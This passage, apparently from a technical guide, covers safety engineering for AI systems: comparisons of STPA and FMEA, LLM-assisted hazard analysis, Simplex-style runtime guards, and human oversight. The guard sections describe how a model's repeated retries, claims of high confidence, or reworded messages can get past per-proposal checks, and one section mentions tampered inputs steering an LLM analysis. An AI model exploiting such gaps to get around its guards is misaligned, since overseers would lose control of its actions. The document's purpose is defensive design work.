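Students reported almost twice as many requirements with STPA as with fault trees, and took about a third longer. With STPA they used nearly all of the two hours allowed, so they might have found more requirements if they had had more time. They rated the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

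The researchers call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of real items that a method finds. But the three shares add up to 100 percent. The total would be higher if the methods had found some of the same requirements and the researchers had counted each one once. The researchers probably counted duplicates separately, since the lists are unlikely to have had nothing in common. Either way, the row shows how long each list was relative to the others, and little about how many dangers each method missed. The comparison is also based on nine group analyses by students, most of whom had little background in safety.

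In *Beyond the ML Model*, the lead author applied FMEA and STPA to three parts of a text-to-image product: how the training data is prepared, how the model is combined with filters, and how an artist uses the result. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. She listed 47 failure modes with FMEA (22, 14 and 11 for the three parts) and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA (22, 16 and 9).

The two methods' findings differed more in content than in number. Both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text could remove new English words, including those used by particular social groups. STPA also revealed problems between teams. The responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements too late, and the product team received no results from the filter that checked finished images. One person did all six analyses, so ideas from one method could have carried over to the other. She did not intend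 any of the lists to be complete, so the equal totals may only reflect when she stopped.

Two other comparisons, neither involving learned models, had different results. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, applied both methods to a car's forward collision-avoidance system and got similar results. The Electric Power Research Institute compared several methods, including fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA, on nuclear plant controls. Leveson has said that only STPA led analysts to the cause of a real incident that they had not been told about. This would be good evidence for STPA, but it is one case, reported by the method's inventor.

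### What STPA cost and found at Google

Google has used STPA on ordinary software since 2021. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) summarises Google's own report on a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate relies on hindsight, because engineers already knew what had gone wrong when they judged what they would have fixed.

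In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article in USENIX's online magazine, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) report that each analysis usually takes "engineer-weeks of work". They also report finding hundreds of scenarios across several systems before any of those scenarios caused an outage.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate the method with an incident from 2021. A program automatically reduced the computing quota of any service that used less than its share. It received a falsely low usage figure for a critical service and scheduled a cut. The program waited several weeks so that someone could object, but it wasn't set up to notify anyone. The cut went ahead and caused a major outage. The engineers had put much more work into the rule for adjusting quotas than into the feedback it relied on, a pattern that Falzone and Treynor Sloss say they often see.

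Smaller analyses take less time. MIT PSAS's *STPA for program management* (2025), a talk on a programme that selects training materials about generative AI, reports a total of about 50 hours for three people. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes a 90-minute session with developers that revealed about three gaps in a design their reviewers were ready to approve.

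The design was for adding road closures to Google Maps. The software would compare each new list of closures with the previous one and add whatever was new. If an addition failed, the next comparison would show no change, so the closure would never appear and Google Maps would route drivers down a street closed for a parade. The designers had assumed the previous list always matched the map. This scenario begins with an ordinary failure, so a careful FMEA might have found it too.

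These accounts show that a useful analysis can take a manageable amount of effort. Google did not report giving the same systems to a team using FMEA or HAZOP, so the evidence does not establish that STPA finds more than other methods for the same effort.

### Objections to STPA

Different analysts may get different results from the same method. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees of the same system, so the problem is not specific to STPA. But STPA analysts must make a difficult choice early on about how much to put into each box of the control diagram. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, calls this a major challenge to teach in a two-day workshop. About half of the people who registered for a later three-day workshop attended, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own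 systems. A project can reduce the variation by having two people draw the diagram separately and compare their versions before continuing.

STPA also produces no probabilities. Klein replies that engineers rarely have enough data to estimate them accurately, and Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the best guide available for severe events without precedent. These are good reasons not to invent numbers, but managers still have to decide what to fix first. Klein's team at Google considers how many ways a scenario could occur and, more importantly, how much it would cost to prevent. The number of ways is a poor substitute for likelihood, since ten causes that each arise once a century will produce a scenario less often than one that arises every week. Where records exist, analysts can find scenarios with STPA and then use the records to estimate how often they occur, as in the hospital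 calculation.

The output can be long and hard to rank. Mylius suggests choosing the most serious loss and analyzing only the unsafe control actions that could lead to it. Analysts still have to draw the whole control diagram, and they may overlook a loss that nobody thought serious. Snover says MIT's version treats every loss as one to eliminate, which suits a nuclear plant better than commercial software, so Google has adapted it.

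Siddique points out that nobody can verify before a system is in use that an analysis found every failure. With STPA, analysts still have to think of the contexts and causes themselves, so Falzone and Treynor Sloss go too far in describing it as a way to find "all of the scenarios". STPA does make some omissions visible, because a reviewer can see which commands the analysts examined and which types they skipped. This is hard to do with notes from a brainstorming session.

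### Using language models to do the analysis

Language models could reduce the time and expertise that these methods require. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* used GPT-4o to help apply a modified STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The analysis listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. GPT-4o could work through all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2, and it merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision.

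Hazards are therefore easier to generate than to check. At two minutes each, a person would need about 39 hours to read the original 1,159. One of the final 50 is that the system has no central dashboard, which is a missing remedy rather than a dangerous state. The researchers designed controls for three of the 50.

Accuracy has also been a problem. Siddique cites a study of four models in which only 19 to 37 percent of the models' HAZOP scenarios were valid, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. Newer models may do much better, but Siddique's main concern is how a model's draft affects the person who reviews it.

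Siddique calls this effect the competence shadow and divides it into four parts. The draft influences what reviewers count as a hazard. Reviewers spend their time checking it instead of looking for what it left out. They doubt their own ideas if the model's draft doesn't include them. Managers then shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes.

In Siddique's illustration, an expert working alone finds 85 percent of the safety issues and the model finds 65 percent. The reviewer keeps everything the model found and searches for the rest, but the four effects multiply the reviewer's ability by 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which leaves about a tenth of it. Together they find:

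0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

The expert would have done better working alone than reviewing a draft. Siddique compares this 68 percent with 88 percent when people and the model work independently and then combine their lists, but the 88 percent assumes three human analysts and the 68 percent only one reviewer. With one person in each arrangement, Siddique's formulas give 84 percent for combining independent lists and 68 percent for reviewing a draft. Combining lists is still better than reviewing a draft, but no longer better than the expert alone.

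The best result, 90 percent, comes from having the expert finish a first analysis and then asking the model to look for gaps. This formula leaves out time pressure. If managers cut the expert's time by 40 percent here too, the result falls to 67 percent, no better than reviewing a draft. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety work, so the percentages are not predictions. But they show why an organisation should protect time for a first human analysis, even when it has a good model.

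The tool that runs the model can also introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which ordinary code creates an entry for every controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The researchers tested five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone landing system. GPT-4o averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. Since the code creates the entries, the difference must come from how many controllers and commands each model identified, or how many entries it marked as not applicable. The counts don't show which model's list was more accurate.

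When one model's answers ended early, the tool recorded eight entries as "not applicable". The log records this, but someone who read only the table could mistake the missing answers for the model's judgements.

Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included a model version that changes between runs, a report issued with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. They derived 21 rules for writing an analysis and eight for running the tool. On 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a safety standard, the 21 rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

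Another of Tetteh and colleagues' results did not hold up. In an early run, the models mentioned all eight of the tool's operating rules only when they had the complete set of instructions. In a controlled repeat, two weaker models mentioned three rules with the complete set and six with no instructions. Tetteh and colleagues disclose this discrepancy, which is a good reason to repeat any AI-assisted analysis before relying on it. They also wrote the rules, the tool and the keyword search that counted the mentions, so an independent team still needs to test whether the tool helps engineers find real hazards.

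### Which method to use

Most AI-enabled systems combine models, software and people, so STPA is usually a sensible place to start. It needs someone who understands the work of several teams, whereas FMEA suits a team that knows one process in detail. No experiment has tested the combinations below, so the recommendations rest mainly on what each method assumes about causes.

| Situation | Start with | Then add |
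|---|---|---|
| Only a written proposal exists, such as a plan for a benefits assistant | STECA | STPA, once there is a design |
| Models, software and people could cause harm while each works as intended | STPA | FMEA for parts that can break or wear out |
| One team wants to check a process it knows well, such as preparing training data | FMEA | A short STPA of how that team works with others |
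| Engineers need to know how often a known event will happen, such as a failed emergency stop | Fault tree | STPA, to look for causes missing from the tree |
| A detailed design specifies what passes between the parts | HAZOP | STPA, if the intended design may itself be wrong |
| Staff have adapted their work around a tool already in use | FRAM | STPA, to turn the findings into constraints |
| Managers must compare the benefits of two safeguards | Quantitative risk model | STPA or HAZOP, to check for missing scenarios |
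| Someone may attack the system | STPA-Sec | A threat catalogue and a red team |
| The team has one afternoon | STPA of one loss and one control loop | A fuller analysis, if it reveals a serious gap |

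## How to design the response to a failure while the system is running

A hazard analysis gives engineers constraints and loss scenarios, but some of those scenarios will still happen. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe what can follow with a four-state model in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A working system enters an error state when something inside it is wrong, such as a world state that omits a worker. If nothing corrects the error in time, the system fails. For example, a faulty train fails safely if it halts and unsafely if it crashes.

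Engineers have three classic strategies for dealing with this:

- **Fault avoidance** prevents the error, through careful design and verification.
- **Fault tolerance** detects the error and returns the system to its working state before it fails.
- **Failure management and resilience** make a failure safe where possible, and get the system working again afterwards.

In the hospital, a model that reads handwriting better would avoid some errors. Queue software that sends every unreadable letter to a clerk would tolerate others. A daily search for letters more than a day old would limit the harm from any that still got lost.

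Bloomfield and Rushby argue that fault avoidance can't be the main strategy for learned models, because nobody understands their inner workings well enough to show that faults are absent. They rely mainly on fault tolerance, which requires a clear definition of an error. The constraints from the hazard analysis provide that definition. Resilience suits losses that people can accept and learn from, but not irreversible ones.

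### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered Simplex, a design that pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, apply it to machines that use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. In the warehouse, it would repeat these steps many times a second:

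1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as driving on at 2 m/s.
2. The guard predicts the robot's state after that action and checks whether the fallback could still keep it safe from there.
3. If so, the robot carries out the action.
4. If not, the guard either changes the action, for example by capping the speed, or switches control to the fallback, which brakes.
5. The guard returns control to the learned controller when the danger has passed.

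Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can be as complex as its developers like, but its proposals take effect only while the guard's conditions hold. The fallback only has to be simple enough to verify, even if it delivers no stock.

Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the robot safe indefinitely, and suppose the robot starts in R. At each step, either the guard approves an action that leaves the robot in R, or the fallback acts and keeps it there. The robot therefore never leaves R, whatever the learned controller proposes. This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but it requires that the fallback works, the guard's check is correct and the guard has accurate information about the robot's state.

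A larger R lets the learned controller keep control for longer. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge R for mobile robots by choosing between several fallback controllers according to the circumstances. Their design kept the robot safe both when they injected faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples was driving.

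The last step, resuming operation, needs as much care as the switch. Negri describes an unsafe control action in which the robot resumes with a person 0.8 metres away because the model's confidence has recovered. A better rule would have the robot resume based on the measured distance to the person, with a margin so that control doesn't switch back and forth.

### Switching while the fallback can still work

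A guard that waits until the robot has violated a constraint acts too late. If a person is standing at distance D, the time left before braking can no longer prevent a collision is:

time left = (D − v²/2a) / v

As before, v is the robot's speed and a its deceleration. The guard has to detect the person, decide to intervene and get the brakes to act within that time:

detection time + decision time + action time ≤ time left

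Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 metre to stop. If it comes round a shelf and a person is standing 1.3 metres ahead, it has 0.3 metres to spare, or 150 milliseconds before it must brake. The guard might need two laser scans to confirm the person (67 milliseconds) and 20 milliseconds to decide. Negri's design allows up to 50 milliseconds to deliver a safety command. The total is 137 milliseconds, so the robot stops just in time, but a third scan would make it too late. At 1 m/s, it would have 1.05 seconds before it must brake, seven times as long. Engineers have to use the slowest time for each step, because a time budget based on averages fails whenever a step takes longer than usual.

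In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) used a simulation to show the effect of intervening late. They gave a self-driving car faulty route commands that could make it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up its fuel budget. They tested each guard in 108 runs.

| Guard | Faults detected | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
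| Simplex guard that checks only driving safety | 0% | 44% |
| Checks the mission's current state | 41% | 44% |
| Predicts the consequences before accepting a command | 59% | 73% |

The guard that checked the current state detected many faults but saved no more missions, because it often intervened too late. It also used the fallback about 30 times per run, compared with about five for the guard that looked ahead. The Simplex guard detected nothing because nobody had given it any mission constraints to check. More than a quarter of the missions remained incomplete even with the best guard.

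### Slowing down before stopping

Negri's original robot can only drive normally or make an emergency stop. Negri proposes adding a supervisor between the human operator and the navigation controller to allow a wider range of responses. A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, drift, delays and failing sensors. A state predictor uses a virtual model of the robot to estimate the risk a moment ahead, and a decision engine selects the response.

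The slides list three responses (a change of mode, a change of speed and an emergency stop) but elsewhere refer to four levels. A version that follows Negri's speed limits might look like this:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Nobody within 2 metres and all inputs normal | Drive at up to 2 m/s |
| A person within 2 metres | Slow to 1 m/s |
| A person within 1 metre, an unfamiliar input or a failing sensor | Slow to 0.5 m/s |
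| A person close to the stopping distance | Stop |
| Stopped in front of an emergency exit | Alert the operator and move away slowly once the path is clear |

A guard that can only stop the robot needs fairly strong evidence before it acts, because false alarms are disruptive. If one scan in 100,000 causes a false alarm, a robot that makes 30 scans a second will stop needlessly about every 56 minutes. In a zone with 40 robots, one will stop about every 83 seconds. A brief slowdown is much less disruptive, so a guard that can also slow the robot can do so on weaker evidence. The slowdown also allows more time to check whether a stop is necessary.

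Graduated responses also add work, because engineers must verify every transition between levels. They don't solve the problem of the workers in yellow vests either, because the speed limits apply only near people whom the model has detected. The supervisor would help only if its monitor flagged the vests as unfamiliar, and Negri doesn't specify how it would do that. A simpler guard could use the laser scanner alone and treat any object that isn't on the map as a person, but the robot would then slow down for every misplaced pallet.

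### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping after a failure can be dangerous or impossible. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a robot that stops in a fire exit blocks people's escape. Driverless taxis can also be a hazard when they stop on city streets. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which these taxis got in the way of emergency services. In *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, Popa (2026) reports that Waymo's cars ran out of charge there over the holiday and blocked traffic.

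A car with an empty battery has no fallback except standing still. Its guard therefore has to monitor the charge as well as the road, and send the car to a parking place while it still has enough charge to get there. The calculation is like the one for braking distance, but with energy instead of distance.

Moving is sometimes the wrong response. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an accident in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise driverless taxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. A fallback therefore needs its own hazard analysis, including situations where its usual action would do harm.

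Designers can avoid some of these situations by narrowing the operational design domain, but they then need a reliable way to detect that the system is leaving the domain and a safe response when it does. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, which now operate in at least 15 US cities, keep meeting situations they have no script for. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that in November 2026 California regulators banned the cars from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. It also issued a recall, in the form of a software update, for problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic.

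Waymo reduced the risk by removing freeways from the domain, without waiting for a better model. But road type is a crude boundary, because a police officer can direct traffic on a quiet street too. Waymo still had to improve how its cars respond to people's instructions.

### How much protection a guard adds

Suppose 100,000 people step into the robots' path over several years. The AI overlooks 1 in 100 of them, and the guard overlooks 1 in 1,000. If the two kinds of miss are independent, the chance that both overlook the same person is:

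0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

That is 1 in 100,000, or one person in total. But the people the AI overlooks may be unusually hard to detect, perhaps because they are crouching or partly hidden. If the guard misses 5 percent of the people the AI overlooks, the chance is:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

That is 1 in 2,000, or 50 people. The guard can overlook 100 people in total in each case, but in the second case the AI also overlooks half of them.

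Engineers therefore need to measure how often the guard misses the AI's actual errors. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, they would need to see it catch about 3,000 errors without a miss. If the AI makes one error per 100 cases, collecting that many errors would take about 300,000 cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers cannot feasibly demonstrate independence at the level a critical system needs, though they can support a modest claim. Rare faults make independence even harder to demonstrate. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen nearly every fault in the first system but only about 1 percent of those in the second, so correcting every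 fault they found would still leave nearly all of the second system's faults in place.

### When the guard needs AI to perceive the world

A guard can use simple physics to check whether a car will hit a pedestrian, but something first has to detect the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a local model, which represents where everything is now, from a domain model, which represents how things move. Engineers can write and verify the domain model, but on a busy street the local model usually comes from learned perception. If the guard uses the same local model as the controller, it can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from that model.

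Sometimes engineers can restrict the task so that a simple guard is enough. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace needs only a conventional navigation system to check its position. A shuttle bus could run on its own fenced track instead of a public road. These guards are easy to verify, but they don't help a taxi company whose customers want to go anywhere in the city.

Another option is to give the guard a simpler perception task. In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that treated her as an object of unknown type might have braked in time, but it would also brake for some harmless objects.

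Different sensors or differently trained models can also reduce how often the system needs its last line of defence, though they don't justify multiplying the error rates. In a nuclear plant, for example, an ordinary control system runs the reactor, a limitation system brings it back within safe limits while it continues to operate, and a simpler shutdown system provides the safety guarantee. In a car, the main model might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. A verified emergency brake would detect an obstacle and stop the car abruptly, but a separate safety model could change lanes earlier, so the brake would rarely have to act.

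The emergency brake still has to cover the relevant hazards, which is hard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They suggest several verified guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. A forward radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a highway guard could look further ahead and control the speed. A detector would select the right guard, and it would also need to be reliable. They give no test results for this proposal.

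For some tasks, the guard can check an output without perceiving the world. A model may write a program in any way if a separate tool can prove that the program meets its specification. Zheng and colleagues recommend a cycle in which the model proposes a solution, a checker looks for errors, and the model uses any counterexample to try again. This works well for code, schedules and proofs. The hard part is then writing the right specification, because the checker will accept a program that meets a wrong one. The checker also can't establish facts about the physical world, such as whether a street is empty.

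The most secure arrangement for a physical machine is therefore a simple guard that uses no AI, with learned guards that act first so that it rarely has to intervene. If no simple guard can cover the hazards, the whole system depends partly on learned perception, and its designers can claim only modest assurance.

### Letting the guard use the model's outputs

A guard with simple perception can stop a vehicle so often that nobody wants to use it. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce these stops without losing the guarantee. They start with a guard that finds obstacles geometrically from laser measurements. It will certainly detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

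y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, the guard would detect anything at least half a metre tall within 20 metres. The car would then have to be able to stop within that distance. With a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², its maximum safe speed would be about 43 km/h.

This guard has no lane information of its own, so it may brake for a car parked in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues let it use the learned model's lane detection, so that it brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores obstacles elsewhere. The guard can also send an obstacle's position to the planner, so that the planner can try to find a safe route before the guard takes over.

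They tested lane sharing in simulation, with a stationary obstacle that the learned model had missed and ten runs for each combination:

| Version | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | Crashed every time | Finished 10 of 10 routes |
| Guard that can only stop | Never crashed, never finished | Finished 1 of 10 |
| Guard with lane information | Never crashed, never finished | Finished 7 of 10 |

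In a separate simulator, where the planner could use the guard's warnings, the car finished 29 of the 39 runs that had an obstacle in its own lane. Bansal and colleagues didn't test the two forms of communication together in one vehicle.

They also prove which outputs the guard may use. It may use lane detection because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. It must not use an output that the obstacle detector relies on, such as cleaned-up sensor data, because a single fault there could disable both the detector and its guard.

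The guarantee applies only when obstacle detection fails by itself. If lane detection fails too, the new guard may assign a real obstacle to the wrong lane. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane-detection fault directly causes dangerous driving, f₂ the chance that an obstacle-detection fault causes it when there is no guard, and f₃ the chance that a lane-detection fault makes the new guard respond wrongly. When both faults occur, the chance of danger is f₁ with the old guard and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with the new one. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ were 20, 90 and 50 percent, the risk would be 20 percent with the old guard, 56 percent with the new one and 92 percent with no guard.

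How often both faults occur together therefore matters a lot. In the experiment, one neural network produced both outputs from the same cameras and laser scanner, so glare or fog could affect both. The proof requires only that neither output feeds into the other, which doesn't make their errors statistically independent. The results also depend on the sensors working and the obstacles being stationary, so they don't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

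### Replacing the model behind the guard

Developers update learned models often, and would like to avoid repeating the safety argument each time. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that a guard's argument can survive any replacement of the model, even by a malicious one, under these conditions:

- The guard calculates the whole set of permitted actions, and every action in the set leaves the fallback able to recover.
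- The model can't affect the machine except through the guard.
- Unverified claims from the model can't weaken the check. A guard that skips the check when the model reports high confidence has given the model a way round it.
- Engineers have certified the fallback in advance.

The chance of a violation is then at most the sum of three risks: that the guard's estimate of the situation is wrong, that it calculates the permitted set incorrectly, and that the certified fallback fails. None of these risks depends on the model, so a worse model will have more proposals blocked and get less work done, but it won't raise the limit on the chance of a violation.

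Many guards don't meet the first condition, because they test each proposal separately. Suppose such a guard wrongly approves 5 percent of dangerous proposals, and the model tries a different one after every refusal. If all its proposals are dangerous and the guard's errors are independent, the chance that the guard approves at least one in k attempts is:

1 − 0.95ᵏ

The chance that at least one attempt gets past the guard is 40 percent after 10 attempts and 92 percent after 50. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, since planners normally try again. If the guard makes the same judgement each time, repeated attempts add no risk, but engineers can't assume this without evidence. Fixing the set of permitted actions in advance avoids the problem, because another attempt doesn't change the set.

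Wan and colleagues also prove that the perception problem limits what a guard can do. Suppose a crouching worker and a cardboard box produce identical sensor readings, and the robot may drive on only if the object is a box. A guard that lets the robot continue for 90 percent of boxes will also let it continue for 90 percent of crouching workers. No decision rule can change this. Designers can instead keep people out of the area, use the fallback, or choose an action that is safe in either case, such as steering round the object.

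### Software agents

Once an agent has sent an email or moved money, it may be too late to respond to a failure. The guard therefore has to check the action before the agent takes it, as in the program that Doshi and colleagues propose for tool calls. There is usually time for this, since a message can wait a few seconds or even hours before it is sent.

Many software agents also lack a verified fallback. Stopping an agent can be unsafe because it can leave a task half finished. Suppose the council's housing-benefit agent is moving 10,000 records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If a guard stops the agent after 4,000, a payment program that still reads the old database will miss 4,000 claimants. The agent should instead copy everything, wait while another program compares the two databases, and keep the old one for a month. Returning to the old database is then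 a fallback that engineers can test in advance.

Other actions need different protection:

| Action | How to limit the harm |
|---|---|
| Changing a file | Save the previous version where the agent can't delete it |
| Sending a routine letter | Hold it for an hour so that staff can cancel it |
| Paying money | Limit each payment and the daily total |
| Disclosing private information | Block it in advance, because nobody can make the recipient forget it |

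The daily limit is necessary because a series of acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable result. An agent with a limit of £150 per payment could still make 100 payments of £100. Similarly, in the driving simulation, a guard that checked only for immediate danger never detected the mission faults.

Retries are a particular concern because an agent can easily reword a blocked message ten times. If the guard is itself a language model that wrongly approves 5 percent of improper messages, the calculation above may apply. To keep the total risk over ten attempts at 5 percent without assuming independence, the guard would have to approve no more than 0.5 percent of improper messages at each attempt. The council could use a fixed rule about recipients wherever possible and alert staff after the first refusal.

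Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards outside the language model to guardrails trained into it. An internal guardrail shares the model's representation of the situation, so one misunderstanding can affect both. They want developers to let customers connect their own external checks. Wan and colleagues' proof covers only a single guard through which every action passes. If an agent has many tools, with separate guards for email, files and payments, engineers still have to analyse how it could combine actions that each guard would allow.

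Some outputs have no formal specification, and their effects can't be undone. If the agent wrongly tells a claimant that she isn't entitled to help, she may give up her flat before anyone finds the mistake. No program can fully check such advice, so the council has to decide whether the agent may give it directly or only draft it for a member of staff who has the time and knowledge to correct it.

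## How to give people an oversight role they can perform

A council officer who approves advice drafted by the housing-benefit agent is a controller, and the agent's output is the process under control. An officer who lacks something a controller needs will approve the agent's mistakes along with its good work. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, writes about nuclear control rooms, where designers have often considered the human role last. He argues that designers who intend to rely on human oversight must design that role from the first day.

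### What an overseer needs

Besides Ashby's four conditions for control, a person needs enough time and skill. For the benefits officer, whose goal is that no claimant receives wrong advice, the rest becomes a checklist:

| Need | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the officer change or refuse a draft, or stop the agent, without a manager's permission? | Count the refusals and ask what happened to the officers who made them |
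| Timely feedback | Does the officer see the claimant's evidence as well as the draft, before the letter goes out? | Watch an officer handle a few real cases |
| Correct process model | Does the officer know which kinds of case the agent gets wrong? | Ask the officer to predict where the agent will fail, then compare with the records |
| Time | Can the officer check every draft properly within the working day? | Time some careful checks and multiply by the number of drafts |
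| Skill | Could the officer reach the right answer alone? | Regularly give the officer cases with no draft |

One missing item can make the others useless, as when people have feedback but no effective control action. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University described people who could oversee driverless cars but could not intervene to prevent a crash.

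People also need enough time to act. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) considers a station that supplies ships with liquid hydrogen. A learned model predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds, so that control-room staff can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. Suppose they need 30 seconds to notice the warning, 90 to compare it with other readings and 60 to close a valve. That leaves 20 seconds, which a second alarm could easily use up. The automatic shutdown still works if they are too slow, so a missed warning should lead to a stoppage rather than an explosion. Designers should look for an automatic backup like this whenever time is short.

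Flehmig and colleagues also propose multiplying the usual risk estimate by a number between 0 and 2 that reflects how well the AI, the operators and the organisation fit together. They give no formula for the number, so one analyst could choose 0.8 and another 1.6 for the same station. But they are right that the usual estimate has a gap. It falls as soon as engineers add a monitor for the AI, even if nobody has trained the operators to respond to it.

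### Approval, supervision and later review

A person can approve each action before it happens, supervise a running process with the power to intervene, or review actions afterwards.

| Form of oversight | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Irreversible actions, in numbers that staff can check properly | Approval becomes a habit when the AI is nearly always right |
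| Supervision with power to intervene | Processes in which harm develops slowly enough for a person to notice and act | Attention fades when nothing happens for a long time |
| Review afterwards | Actions that staff can reverse | Some people are harmed before the review |

To choose between prior approval, supervision and later review, designers can compare how quickly an action causes lasting harm with how quickly a person could respond. If a housing-benefit agent proposes to stop a claimant's payments, an officer should approve this first, because the claimant could miss the rent. Supervision is enough for a routine letter that the system holds for an hour before sending, and a weekly review is enough if the agent only corrects the spelling of street names.

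Supervision may be the hardest of the three to do well, even though it looks like a comfortable middle course. Bye asks whether people can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has never done the work by hand will be able to review it.

### The workload sum

Suppose a hospital's monitoring system raises 40 alerts an hour and a nurse needs two minutes to check each one. The nurse can check 30 an hour, so the backlog grows by 10 every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 alerts are waiting, and a new alert at the end of the queue waits two hours and 40 minutes before anyone looks at it.

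The nurse could keep up by spending 90 seconds on each alert, which would make each check a quarter shorter. The records would then show that a person had reviewed every alert, but not what the nurse had skipped.

Even a workload below the limit can cause long delays, because alerts arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and some take much longer to check than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review, in hours:

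average time = 1 / (c − a)

Here c is the number of alerts the nurse can check in an hour and a is the number that arrive. When c is 30, the average is 10 minutes if 24 alerts arrive each hour, 20 minutes if 27 do, and an hour if 29 do. A manager who fills the last 10 percent of the nurse's time therefore makes urgent alerts wait several times as long.

The hospital can add a second nurse, send fewer alerts or sort them so that the most serious come first. Sending fewer alerts is cheapest, but somebody has to find out what the discarded alerts contained, for instance by checking 20 at random each week. The same calculation applies to engineers who review code that AI agents write.

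### Automation bias

Even when people have enough time, they may accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers call this automation bias. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias produces. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

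In simulator studies that Stein cites, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not. Stein also cites the Patriot missile crews who shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in the system's target classifications and to training that put too little weight on verifying those classifications.

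Medicine has the most controlled evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

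| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was misleading. The figures don't show how they would have done without a suggestion, and the AI was simulated, so the drop in accuracy in a working clinic could be larger or smaller.

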